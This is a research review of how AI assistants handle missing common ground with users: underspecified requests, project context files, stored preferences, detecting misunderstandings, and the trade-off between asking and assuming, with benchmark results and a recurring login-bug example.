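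*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with requirements that the user never mentions. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone plays different sound in each ear and sends most of it to the right, so after connecting the AirPods, the assistant has to combine the channels and centre the balance. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the assistant also has to press play again. It can discover all this by checking the phone's settings.

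The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks and, on average, 72.7% of the requirements in each task. These scores are a poor guide to how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the assistant could have found the missing information. The assistant often acted without checking sources such as the calendar or the current settings. Extra reasoning, which can't replace looking up that information, raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points.

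### Leaving out one kind of information at a time

To find out which kind of information matters most, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. The goal is the result the person wants. "Context" here means only the files, sources and tools the assistant needs, and the constraints are what it may open or change.

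In October 2026 they reported results for two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each running in four different agent programs.

| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal was vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal was missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context was vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
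| Context was missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints were vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints were missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is usually noticeable because the assistant doesn't finish. When a constraint was missing, the assistants finished just as often as with the full request, but every finished job broke a rule. A person who looked only at the result, like the developer whose customers can log in again, would see nothing wrong.

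The zero in the last row needs careful reading, though, because Huang and colleagues judged the assistants by rules they had removed from the request. In one scheduling task, they took out the instruction not to open certain private material. A human assistant who didn't know the rule might have opened the material too. The result shows the importance of stating such limits more than it shows carelessness.

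The figures for missing goals may also look worse than they should because some assistants reasonably stopped to ask what the person wanted. Nobody answered, so those runs counted as unfinished.

Vague context increased the amount of text the assistants processed more than any other gap did. They processed about 181,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, compared with 107,000 for the full request. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistants did the extra processing to find and compare possible sources.

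In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 176 cases in which junior researchers added information to a question after seeing the answer from an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. In 45% of them the original question lacked scope, such as a time period or place. In 37% it lacked a precise term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

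They then removed these details from questions in three existing benchmarks and tested DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Without the scope or the precise terms, the reports covered much less of what the full question asked for. Removing preferences generally hurt the reports less, and the difference could often have been due to chance.

The comparison puts preferences at a slight disadvantage. Only 150 questions contained preferences to remove, compared with 477 that had a scope, so a real effect was harder to detect. The scoring also rewarded coverage of the subject, so a six-page report could score well even if it might annoy someone who had asked for a short table.

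Citations were no less accurate when details were missing. An agent could therefore write a well-supported report that answered a different question, and checking its sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Written guides for coding assistants

Developers often write a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that records what an assistant should know about a project. It might describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and what style to follow. Many coding tools load this file automatically at the start of a session.

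*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written one. The assistants attempted each task with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file. The table shows how often the resulting code passed all the tests.

| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
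|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average increase in cost | | 23% | 19% |

The developers' files did about four percentage points better than the machine-written ones, which is more than chance would easily explain. But neither kind was clearly better or worse than having no file.

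The assistants did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. But descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help them reach the relevant code any sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one section at a time from the machine-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the overview, the tool advice or the testing advice made no clear difference to success, but removing the testing advice lowered the cost by 16% to 21%.

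*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the opposite effect on efficiency. With a context file, assistants wrote about 20% less text and finished about 20% sooner on average.

One project in Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests how both findings could be true. Its context file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and an attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. A note about testing can therefore save time if it helps the assistant avoid a slow step, or waste time if it adds a step the task doesn't need. This comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

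Overall, Khatri found no measurable effect on success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. In the failures that came closest to passing, the assistants seemed to lack skill more than information. One task required a program to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the assistant wrote code that retried after they had failed. A guide to the project wouldn't have corrected that choice. With at most 17 tasks per model, however, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

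Both studies measured success by whether the code passed its tests, which doesn't cover much of what developers put in these files. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text. The model's code passed all 171 checks, but Jinja's contributor guide also requires a note in the list of changes, which the model hadn't added.

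He and colleagues built a program that extracts such rules from a project's documents and code. They gave the rules to three models and checked whether the results of 121 tasks worked and followed the rules. The table shows how well the models met requirements such as tests, documentation and notes on changes.

| Model | No added guidance | General documentation | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
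| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The general documentation explained how each project worked but did little to help the models follow its rules. An assistant can read an accurate description of a project and still not know which parts are obligations. With the extracted rules, the share of tasks on which the models passed the tests was also 6 to 9 percentage points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Even the best model passed the tests and followed every applicable rule on only ten of the 121 tasks.

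A written guide seems most useful for habits that an assistant couldn't guess and that tests don't check. It helps much less when the assistant has misunderstood the engineering problem.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied coding assistants outside experiments by comparing instructions in real context files with 6,541 sets of changes the assistants had made. The assistants followed the instructions more often than not. They followed some instructions consistently and others never. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one set of changes and so could only score 0% or 100%. The researchers also couldn't check instructions like "run the linter" (a program that looks for style errors), since the finished code doesn't show whether the assistant ran it.

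The study also doesn't show that the files caused the compliance. For example, an assistant that always writes descriptive names will appear to obey an instruction to do so.

### Remembering what a person likes

Project guides apply to everyone who works on the code, but an assistant may also store facts about one person. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of a user who says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An assistant that remembers her remark should leave out jazz clubs, though they're an obvious suggestion for most visitors.

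The benchmark in that paper, PrefEval, uses questions where the ordinary answer would conflict with a preference the user has already revealed. This is a good test of whether an assistant has forgotten a preference. But because the preference is always relevant, the benchmark can't detect the opposite mistake of using a preference where it doesn't belong, so an assistant that mentioned jazz in every answer might score quite well.

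Suppose the same user is planning the trip for her father, who loves jazz. The stored fact is still true, but using it would spoil the recommendations. *iPrefBench* (2026) includes some broadly similar cases in tasks on a simulated phone. In some, the current instruction overrides what the user normally does. In others, the user's recent behaviour shows that their preferences are changing, or the option they prefer isn't available. An assistant that only looks up the user's usual choice will get these cases wrong.

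Assistants also fail to use earlier sessions when they should. *π-Bench* (2026) reports that some treated a message as self-contained when it depended on something the user had already settled with them. They often gave a plausible answer to the message alone, and the user had to point out what they had missed.

Information about the items under discussion can help an assistant more than a person's history does. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested assistants that recommended products such as clothes, films and books. All the models did well when they had the user's full preferences from the start, but none did as well when they had to work them out through conversation. Adding the user's past ratings brought minimal gains, while adding full descriptions of the items that came up in conversation helped substantially. Old ratings may show someone's general taste but not what she wants this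 time, and an assistant that knows the items can tell her about features she hadn't thought to ask for.

Some preferences can't be in any profile. *AcCoRD* (2026) points out that people may withhold a preference, have only half formed it, or not know about it until something in the conversation brings it out. The developer in the login example may have no opinion about how many minutes a locked-out customer should wait until the assistant points out that she has to pick a number. People also hold some preferences loosely. If "small changes" and "fix the real cause" conflict, the assistant needs to know which one she would give up, and her past choices may not show that.

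### When more context makes things worse

Telling an assistant everything can make it less likely to follow each instruction. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when asked to.

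These are 2024 models, and newer ones may cope with longer lists. As a partial remedy that doesn't depend on a stronger model, the researchers had a program search for the best set of requirements to state and leave out the rest. This improved Llama's results by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. Many of the requirements in developers' own prompts were unnecessary because models usually met them anyway.

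Information can also be redundant if the assistant can find it elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all the other documentation from the projects. The machine-written context files, which hadn't helped before, then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A summary is useful when a project has no other documents, but it mostly adds text to process when the assistant can already read the documents it summarizes.

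Outdated information is riskier than redundant information because the assistant may act on it. If a guide still describes last year's login system, the assistant could lose time working on code that no longer runs, especially if it follows the guide reliably.

A rule can also be up to date but too broad. In Jinja, the functions that pick the first, last or a random item from a list all return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. But the function that adds up a list returns zero, and the one that joins pieces of text returns empty text. Someone who looked only at the first three might conclude that every function that reduces a list to one value should return "undefined", and an assistant that applied that rule would break the other two. The program from He et al. looks for such exceptions and narrows the rule before passing it on. Even so, only 86% of the rules in a checked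 sample were correct.

Records of permissions need similar care. If the developer once let the assistant unlock a customer's account during an emergency, a note saying "may unlock accounts" would make that exception look like a standing permission. A useful record would include the reason for the exception and when it stopped applying.

### Stored information and information people can count on

A developer can leave a fact out of a request only if she knows that the assistant has it and will use it. Storing the fact in the assistant's memory isn't enough to make it common ground.

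Some coding tools keep instructions in "skills", which the assistant loads only when they seem relevant. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that if a team puts a general rule in a skill, the assistant will break it in every session that doesn't trigger that skill. A developer who knows the rule is stored still can't know whether the assistant will load it when she types "fix the login bug".

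If the tool loads a file every time, she has a better reason not to repeat the file's instructions in her request. The assistant still may not follow all of them, since Voria and colleagues found instructions that assistants never followed. She learns which instructions she can rely on by watching what the assistant does, much as a director in the tangram game learns which names work.

An assistant with personal memory may also act on information that the user doesn't know it has. Suppose the assistant has noticed in earlier sessions that the developer accepts small changes and rejects large ones, so it now makes the smallest fix it can without saying why. Even if the assistant is right about her preference, she doesn't know it has stored that preference, so she may take the small fix as a sign that the problem was small.

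An assistant can turn an inference into common ground by stating it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* suggests that when a person keeps correcting the assistant's work in the same way, the assistant should draft a general rule for the team to approve. The team can then narrow the rule if it is too broad, and everyone knows it exists.

For the login bug, the developers could also add a test that fails if the program allows more than five attempts. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* recommends storing such a test with the rule it protects and the reason for that rule. Without the reason, the next assistant might conclude that the test is out of date and change the five to fifty in the test too.

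## How can an assistant tell that common ground is missing?

When the assistant raised the login limit to fifty, the code ran and the tests passed, so nothing in its own work showed a problem. It could have discovered that it was missing something only from the developer's reaction, another reading of her request, or the company's security policy. Researchers have tested how well models use each of these, and so far models have missed many gaps and often reported ones that weren't there.

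### Four kinds of gap

Common ground can be missing in several ways, which leave different evidence in a conversation.

| Gap | In the login request | What it tends to leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacks a fact | It doesn't know about the promise to the insurer | A correction, once the developer sees the new limit |
| The person lacks a fact | She doesn't know that the program never resets its count | A question, or an odd next step |
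| Both have the fact but read it differently | By "five failed attempts" she means five in a row, and the assistant means five in total | Agreement, then rephrasing or repeated requests |
| Each wrongly thinks something is shared | The assistant once offered to unlock accounts and took her silence as a yes, while she assumes it knows it has to ask | Silence, until the assistant acts |

An assistant can often look up a fact it lacks. *AcCoRD* reports that in 8 of 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 11 of 30 failures in everyday apps, the assistant acted before getting the information it needed. One assistant had to delete a payment card from several apps. It deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app stored it.

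Two people can also read the same words differently without noticing. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) describes a support chat in which a helper suggested that a user "try" a command. The user typed the word "try" as part of the command, and neither of them noticed the misunderstanding until the computer returned an error because it couldn't find a command called "try".

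A wrong answer doesn't always mean that common ground is missing. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) gives the example of asking who designed a building. A model that answers "an architect" has misread the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it but got the fact wrong.

Sometimes the person hasn't decided what they want. In an example from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account. The manager rejects the colleague's written analysis, asks for a call to the client, and finally settles on a short summary for a meeting. Reading the first request more carefully would not have helped, because the manager hadn't yet decided what they wanted. An assistant can suspect this when the person asks for something different each time.

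### Corrections, rephrasing and restarts

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for evidence of trouble in three collections of conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat contain people's conversations with assistants built on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the grounding acts in each turn:

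- Some acts move the conversation on, such as acknowledging what the other said or asking a follow-up question that builds on it.
- Some reduce doubt. A participant may ask for clarification ("Do you want a story or a plan to write one?") or over-respond, which means giving more than the other person asked for.
- Others deal with a misunderstanding. The person may repair it directly ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), reformulate the same request, or restart with it in a new session within 30 minutes.

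People clarified in 6% of their turns with AI assistants, and the assistants clarified in 2% of theirs. People also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants. These figures compare the assistants with their own users, who had a different role, although the paper's summary describes the models as three times less likely than humans to clarify. In MultiWOZ, the people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

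The AI assistants differed more from the human assistants in how much they wrote, over-responding in 45% of their turns compared with 5%. Users repaired or reformulated something in roughly a fifth of their turns with an AI assistant and in at most 7% with a human one. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of these differences. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions were restarts.

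Later trouble was more likely after early trouble. In WildChat, 12% of first messages dealt with a misunderstanding, and when one did, the next message did too 30% of the time. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. This doesn't show that one misunderstanding caused the next, since some requests are harder than others and some people are quicker to complain. An assistant could still treat an early misunderstanding as a warning, although about 70% of the time the next message didn't deal with one.

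Predicting trouble before it starts is much harder. Shaikh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from a person's message alone, what kind of grounding act that person would make next. It scored 0.61 on AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini with a few examples scored 0.51.

The researchers then used this forecaster to choose 1,740 WildChat requests for a benchmark called Rifts. One request that calls for clarification is "I need to remove a heart". Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no clarification or follow-up and on 2% of the rest, because they nearly always answered directly. However, the labels reflect how users had reacted to models from 2023 and 2024, so a request may count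 as unclear partly because an old model handled it badly.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Half of them contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the person's progress. In 42% of those, the person left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 19%, the person's omission was the only cause. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations. A model assigned these labels, and the researchers refined its instructions on only ten sample conversations per label, so the exact shares may be off.

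In half of the conversations with friction, the person corrected the assistant or supplied what was missing, and 62% of these repairs helped. In another 22%, the person reformulated the request, which more often didn't help. The assistant can tell from the new wording that it went wrong, but it may not be able to tell which part it misread.

Other reactions reveal even less. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes people who write only "try again" or "that's not right", or give up. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated prompts as a broad sign that a conversation has stalled. A message like "I don't get your answer" is more specific because it shows that the person is the one missing something.

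### When nobody complains

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those conversations, the person gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A system that watched for clear complaints would have caught only 12% of the conversations with failures.

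In a common failure that Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, the assistant pursues a different goal from the person's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither points this out. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing. Visible failures were most associated with software development, where people can often check whether an answer works.

These figures partly reflect how people use chatbots. In 63% of the conversations, the person sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. Also, AI models assigned the labels, and the people in the conversations might not have considered every labeled case a failure.

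Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Failure rates fell from 42% to under 10%. Nearly all the remaining failures were invisible, but that was almost inevitable because nobody was there to react to the new answers. The change in silent assumptions is more informative. The share of answers containing one fell only from 16% to 10% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original models.

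Coding assistants make such assumptions too. *ClarEval* (2026) found that this was their most common failure when they had only one turn. For example, an assistant might take "clean up the data" to mean deleting every row with a missing value.

### Which signs do models notice?

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether models could find the places where two people had stopped understanding each other. The researchers also call this friction, but they count only disruptions caused by differing beliefs about the common ground. Three computer science students marked these places in 200 chats between users of the Ubuntu operating system.

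GPT-4o found 71% of the instances the students had marked, but only 40% of its flags were correct. It flagged 495 instances, compared with the students' 266.

The students also often disagreed with one another. The researchers compared pairs of students' marks using F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.51 against the final annotations, which is within the range for pairs of students.

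GPT-4o was better at finding instances in which someone had explicitly asked for an explanation or correction. Such requests appeared in 77% of the instances it found, compared with 65% of those it missed. The missed instances also tended to come later in the chat, when understanding them required more of the earlier conversation.

In one chat that it missed, the helper suggested nmap, a tool for checking network connections. The user replied "how about nmap?", meaning "how do I use it?" The helper took this as a suggestion and answered, "yeah, i said nmap". Both were talking about the same tool, and nothing looked wrong until the user explained the question.

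When GPT-4o did find the right place, its explanation of the cause at least partly matched the students' in 92% of the cases experts checked, but it missed the cause of the "try" mistake.

### Listening to other people's conversations

An assistant may also join a conversation that others have already started, such as a team's chat. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds. The human matchers had got every picture right. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average accuracy of any model in any round, at 76.5%.

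People also have trouble following conversations they overhear. In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment, overhearers placed about 80% of the figures correctly in the first round and 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round placed only 68% to 73% correctly. The 2025 study had no human overhearers, so it can't show whether people would have beaten the models on these transcripts.

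Human overhearers improve as they listen, but the models didn't improve consistently, even though they could reread every word. In follow-up tests with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, giving the models the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. When GPT-4o got all four transcripts at once, its score on the last round of baskets fell by 26 points. An assistant with this weakness could have a team's whole chat history and still not know what the team means by a name.

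### Do these two people mean the same landmark?

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested whether a model that overhears two people can tell if they mean the same thing. They used transcripts in which one person, the giver, explains a route on a map and another, the follower, draws it on a slightly different map. In one case, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one, so when the giver says "the parked van" and means the upper van, the follower thinks of the lower one.

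The annotations cover 13,077 expressions in 128 conversations and record each person's interpretation separately. The two interpretations matched 72% of the time. In most of the other cases (3,403), the listener hadn't yet settled on a landmark. The two people had settled on different landmarks in only 239 cases.

The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba. It read the conversation with one expression marked and had to answer yes or no to whether the two people interpreted that expression the same way. The table shows how often it was right on matches and on mismatches, which include the pending cases.

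| What the model had besides the conversation | Right on matches | Right on mismatches | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 68% | 52% |
| Both maps | 82% | 52% | 73% |
| Giver's map only | 88% | 44% | 79% |
| Follower's map only | 87% | 41% | 79% |
| Written list of landmarks on each map | 76% | 53% | 68% |
| Written description of the differences | 81% | 53% | 72% |
| Blank images | 22% | 91% | 18% |
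| Maps with landmarks from an unrelated pair | 22% | 88% | 19% |

With both maps, the model correctly identified many more matches but fewer mismatches. The last two rows are controls. Blank images and unrelated landmarks made the model answer yes much less often, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any picture. Written information about the landmarks had nearly the same effect as the maps, so the shift came from the content rather than the pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated what the two people could share as evidence of what they did share.

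The model's overall accuracy with both maps was 74%, only slightly better than the 72% it would get by answering yes every time. A fairer measure is the average of its scores on matches and mismatches, where guessing gets 50%. That average rose from 63% without maps to 67% with both.

Even that small gain depended on letting the model read past the marked expression to the end of that stage of the route, by which point the two people had often sorted out a misunderstanding. The researchers also ran a version that stopped at the line containing the expression, which is closer to an assistant's position in a live conversation. In that version, giving the model both maps raised its score on matches from 41% to 77% but lowered its score on mismatches from 86% to 50%, so the average barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%. The maps made the model more likely to answer yes, but no better at telling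 matches from mismatches.

The model was especially poor at finding real misunderstandings. With hindsight but no maps, it recognised 47% of the cases in which the two people had settled on different landmarks, compared with 46% with both maps and 26% with only the follower's map. It was also overconfident about mismatches, and the amount by which its confidence exceeded its accuracy grew from about 24 percentage points without maps to 40 with both.

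The model answered yes more often when people kept mentioning a landmark. When it had both maps, its share of yes answers rose from 55% for landmarks mentioned once to 79% for those mentioned at least nine times. People tend to keep using a name after they have agreed on it, but they can also repeat "the parked van" many times while looking at different vans.

Li and colleagues tried four other models. Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B also answered yes more often with both maps, though Gemma-3-12B did so only 23% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes less often, dropping from 37% to 23%. The Gemma models made more mistakes in reading the maps, which may have reduced the effect.

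All five models are small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and they couldn't ask either person a question. The results don't show how a leading model from late 2026 would do, or whether any of these models would make the same mistake if it were a participant itself.

### Sampling several readings of a request

An assistant can look for ambiguity in a request before anyone reacts. It writes several possible readings, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how spread out the readings are across the groups. The usual measure is entropy, calculated as in the road-crossing game, except that p is now the share of readings in each group.

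Suppose an assistant samples ten readings of "fix the login bug". Five involve resetting the count of failed attempts after a successful login, three involve raising the limit on failed attempts, and two involve shortening the time an account stays locked. The entropy across these three groups is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or 1.49 bits. That is close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three groups, so the assistant should doubt that it knows what the developer wants. If nine readings had agreed and one had differed, the entropy would have been 0.47 bits.

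Many earlier methods compared the model's answers under each reading of a question. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that this can miss real ambiguity and also suggest ambiguity where there is none. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same building either way. A clear question can also produce several answers because the model doesn't know the right one.

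Nahum and colleagues therefore calculated entropy from the readings alone. On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, this gave a slightly higher average AUROC (63.3%) than the methods that used answers (60.9%), and the model had to write far less text. Given one ambiguous question and one clear one, the better method still scores the clear one as more ambiguous over a third of the time.

### Ten identical mistakes

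If all ten readings of the login request call for raising the limit, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten had identified the real bug. Sampling shows whether a model's readings agree with one another, not whether they agree with the developer's. If the model has no information about the promise to the insurer, every sample will omit it.

*SilentProbe* (2026) describes a case in which models had to search for certified pre-owned cars through an online service. The service's instructions listed only "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified cars. The models sent "used" in all 23 requests, and the service returned a plausible list of the wrong cars with no error message.

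In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified the word "bug" in a software context, and its entropy was low.

Related research on factual mistakes suggests that stable errors are common in some models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten new samples. Agreement between samples barely distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models repeated the same medical mistakes more often, but consistency within a single model didn't predict where its mistakes would be.

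Entropy also doesn't depend on which reading the assistant acts on. If four samples agree and one differs, the entropy is the same whether the assistant follows the four or the one. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) points this out but finds that it rarely mattered in practice.

*CLAIM* (2026) tries to reduce the blind spot by adding a separate check for missing information, such as an unclear reference or an absent constraint. This should help when a request is visibly incomplete, but it's less likely to help with "fix the login bug", which looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the insurer.

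Models show a similar weakness when they estimate the probabilities themselves. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) returned to their puzzle task and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely it was that the Helper meant each available piece. Between the most detailed instructions and the vaguest, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits, which is roughly the difference between 4 equally likely pieces and 16. When the researchers added easily confused pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy barely changed. The models' estimates reflected how vague the wording was much better than how many pieces it fitted.

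Poelitz and colleagues also asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from the Helper's position. With only the AI's original message, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, for moves they knew were wrong, an expression of doubt. With these additions, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves but also rejected 26% of the right ones.

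A real assistant isn't told which of its moves are wrong. When the model's own entropy determined where doubt was expressed, people deferred to the expressions of doubt but didn't make better decisions. A false alarm can do harm here by making a person reject a correct move.

### Checking against files, past choices and reactions

An assistant that treats every request as unclear will never miss a gap in common ground, so a method's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. A system called *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest share in its comparison. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Because this overall rate is lower than its rate on vague instructions, its rate on clear ones must be lower still, which means it asked an unnecessary question on more than 16% of them.

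Evidence from outside the model can reveal missing context that repeated sampling can't. For the login bug, the assistant could search for a security policy before changing the limit. But searching won't help if the information was never recorded. *iPrefBench* separates details an assistant can infer from a person's phone history, such as a usual choice, from those it can learn only by asking, such as today's occasion. It also tests whether assistants ask about things they could have inferred.

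Past conversations can mislead an assistant into thinking something is settled. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of conversation histories in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one pair, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in the first history and moves on without answering in the second. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

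A pair counted as correct only if the assistant got both cases right, so always acting or always asking would score zero, and flipping a coin between the two would score 0.25. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash with several memory systems, and the best score was 0.23. On pairs that tested whether the assistant kept to the situations the user had agreed to, the best score was 0.43.

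Giving the assistants more information about past proposals often made them perform worse. In 26% of cases, Qwen with a memory system called Mem0 carried out proposals that the user had ignored. When Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen the content of the assistant's earlier proposals, this rose to 53%. As in the map study, the models seem to have treated something that could have been shared as if it were shared.

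Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal raised Qwen's score on the pairs from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41, but Gemini's stayed near zero. A useful memory of the developer's conversations would therefore record that the assistant offered to unlock accounts and that she never answered.

The person's reaction is often the best outside evidence, if it is detailed enough. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether Gemini-3-Flash could fix errors planted in written answers. The model fixed 81.7% without feedback. Feedback that named the problem but not the solution, such as "I think the location is wrong", raised this to 90.9%. A bare "Wrong" raised it to only 84.9%, and in one of the four sets of tests it lowered the success rate by about five points. The feedback always pointed to a real error, so the test doesn't measure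 how often a mistaken complaint would make the model spoil a good answer.

If the developer types only "wrong", the assistant might change the limit from fifty to a hundred. If she types "we can't change the limit", the assistant knows to look for the bug elsewhere, even though it still doesn't know about the insurer.

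## When context is missing, should an assistant ask, assume or act?

Suppose the assistant sees that the login program locks accounts after five wrong passwords, and it isn't sure whether the developer would want that limit changed. It has several options:

- It can look for a security policy in the company's files.
- It can ask her whether the limit has to stay at five.
- It can state an assumption and go ahead: "I'm keeping the limit at five and resetting the count after each successful login."
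- It can show her a partial result, such as the cause of the bug and the change it would make.
- It can make the change on a separate copy of the code and undo it if she objects.

Searching the files takes none of her time, so it usually makes sense to search them first. If the files don't have the answer, the choice depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble a question would be.

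### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, C the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question. If the assistant guesses, it can expect to cost the developer (1 − p) × C. If it asks, it costs her q. So it should ask when:

(1 − p) × C > q

Suppose a wrong guess causes 30 minutes of rework and a question takes two minutes to read and answer. An assistant that is 80% confident should ask, because guessing would lead to an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of rework. At 95% confidence, the average falls to 1.5 minutes, so it should proceed. The two options take the same time on average when confidence is 1 − 2/30, or about 93%.

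The rule assumes that the assistant's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. An assistant that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will act without asking and lose an average of four minutes per request compared with asking. Measuring entropy over possible readings of the request doesn't fix this if every reading contains the same mistake.

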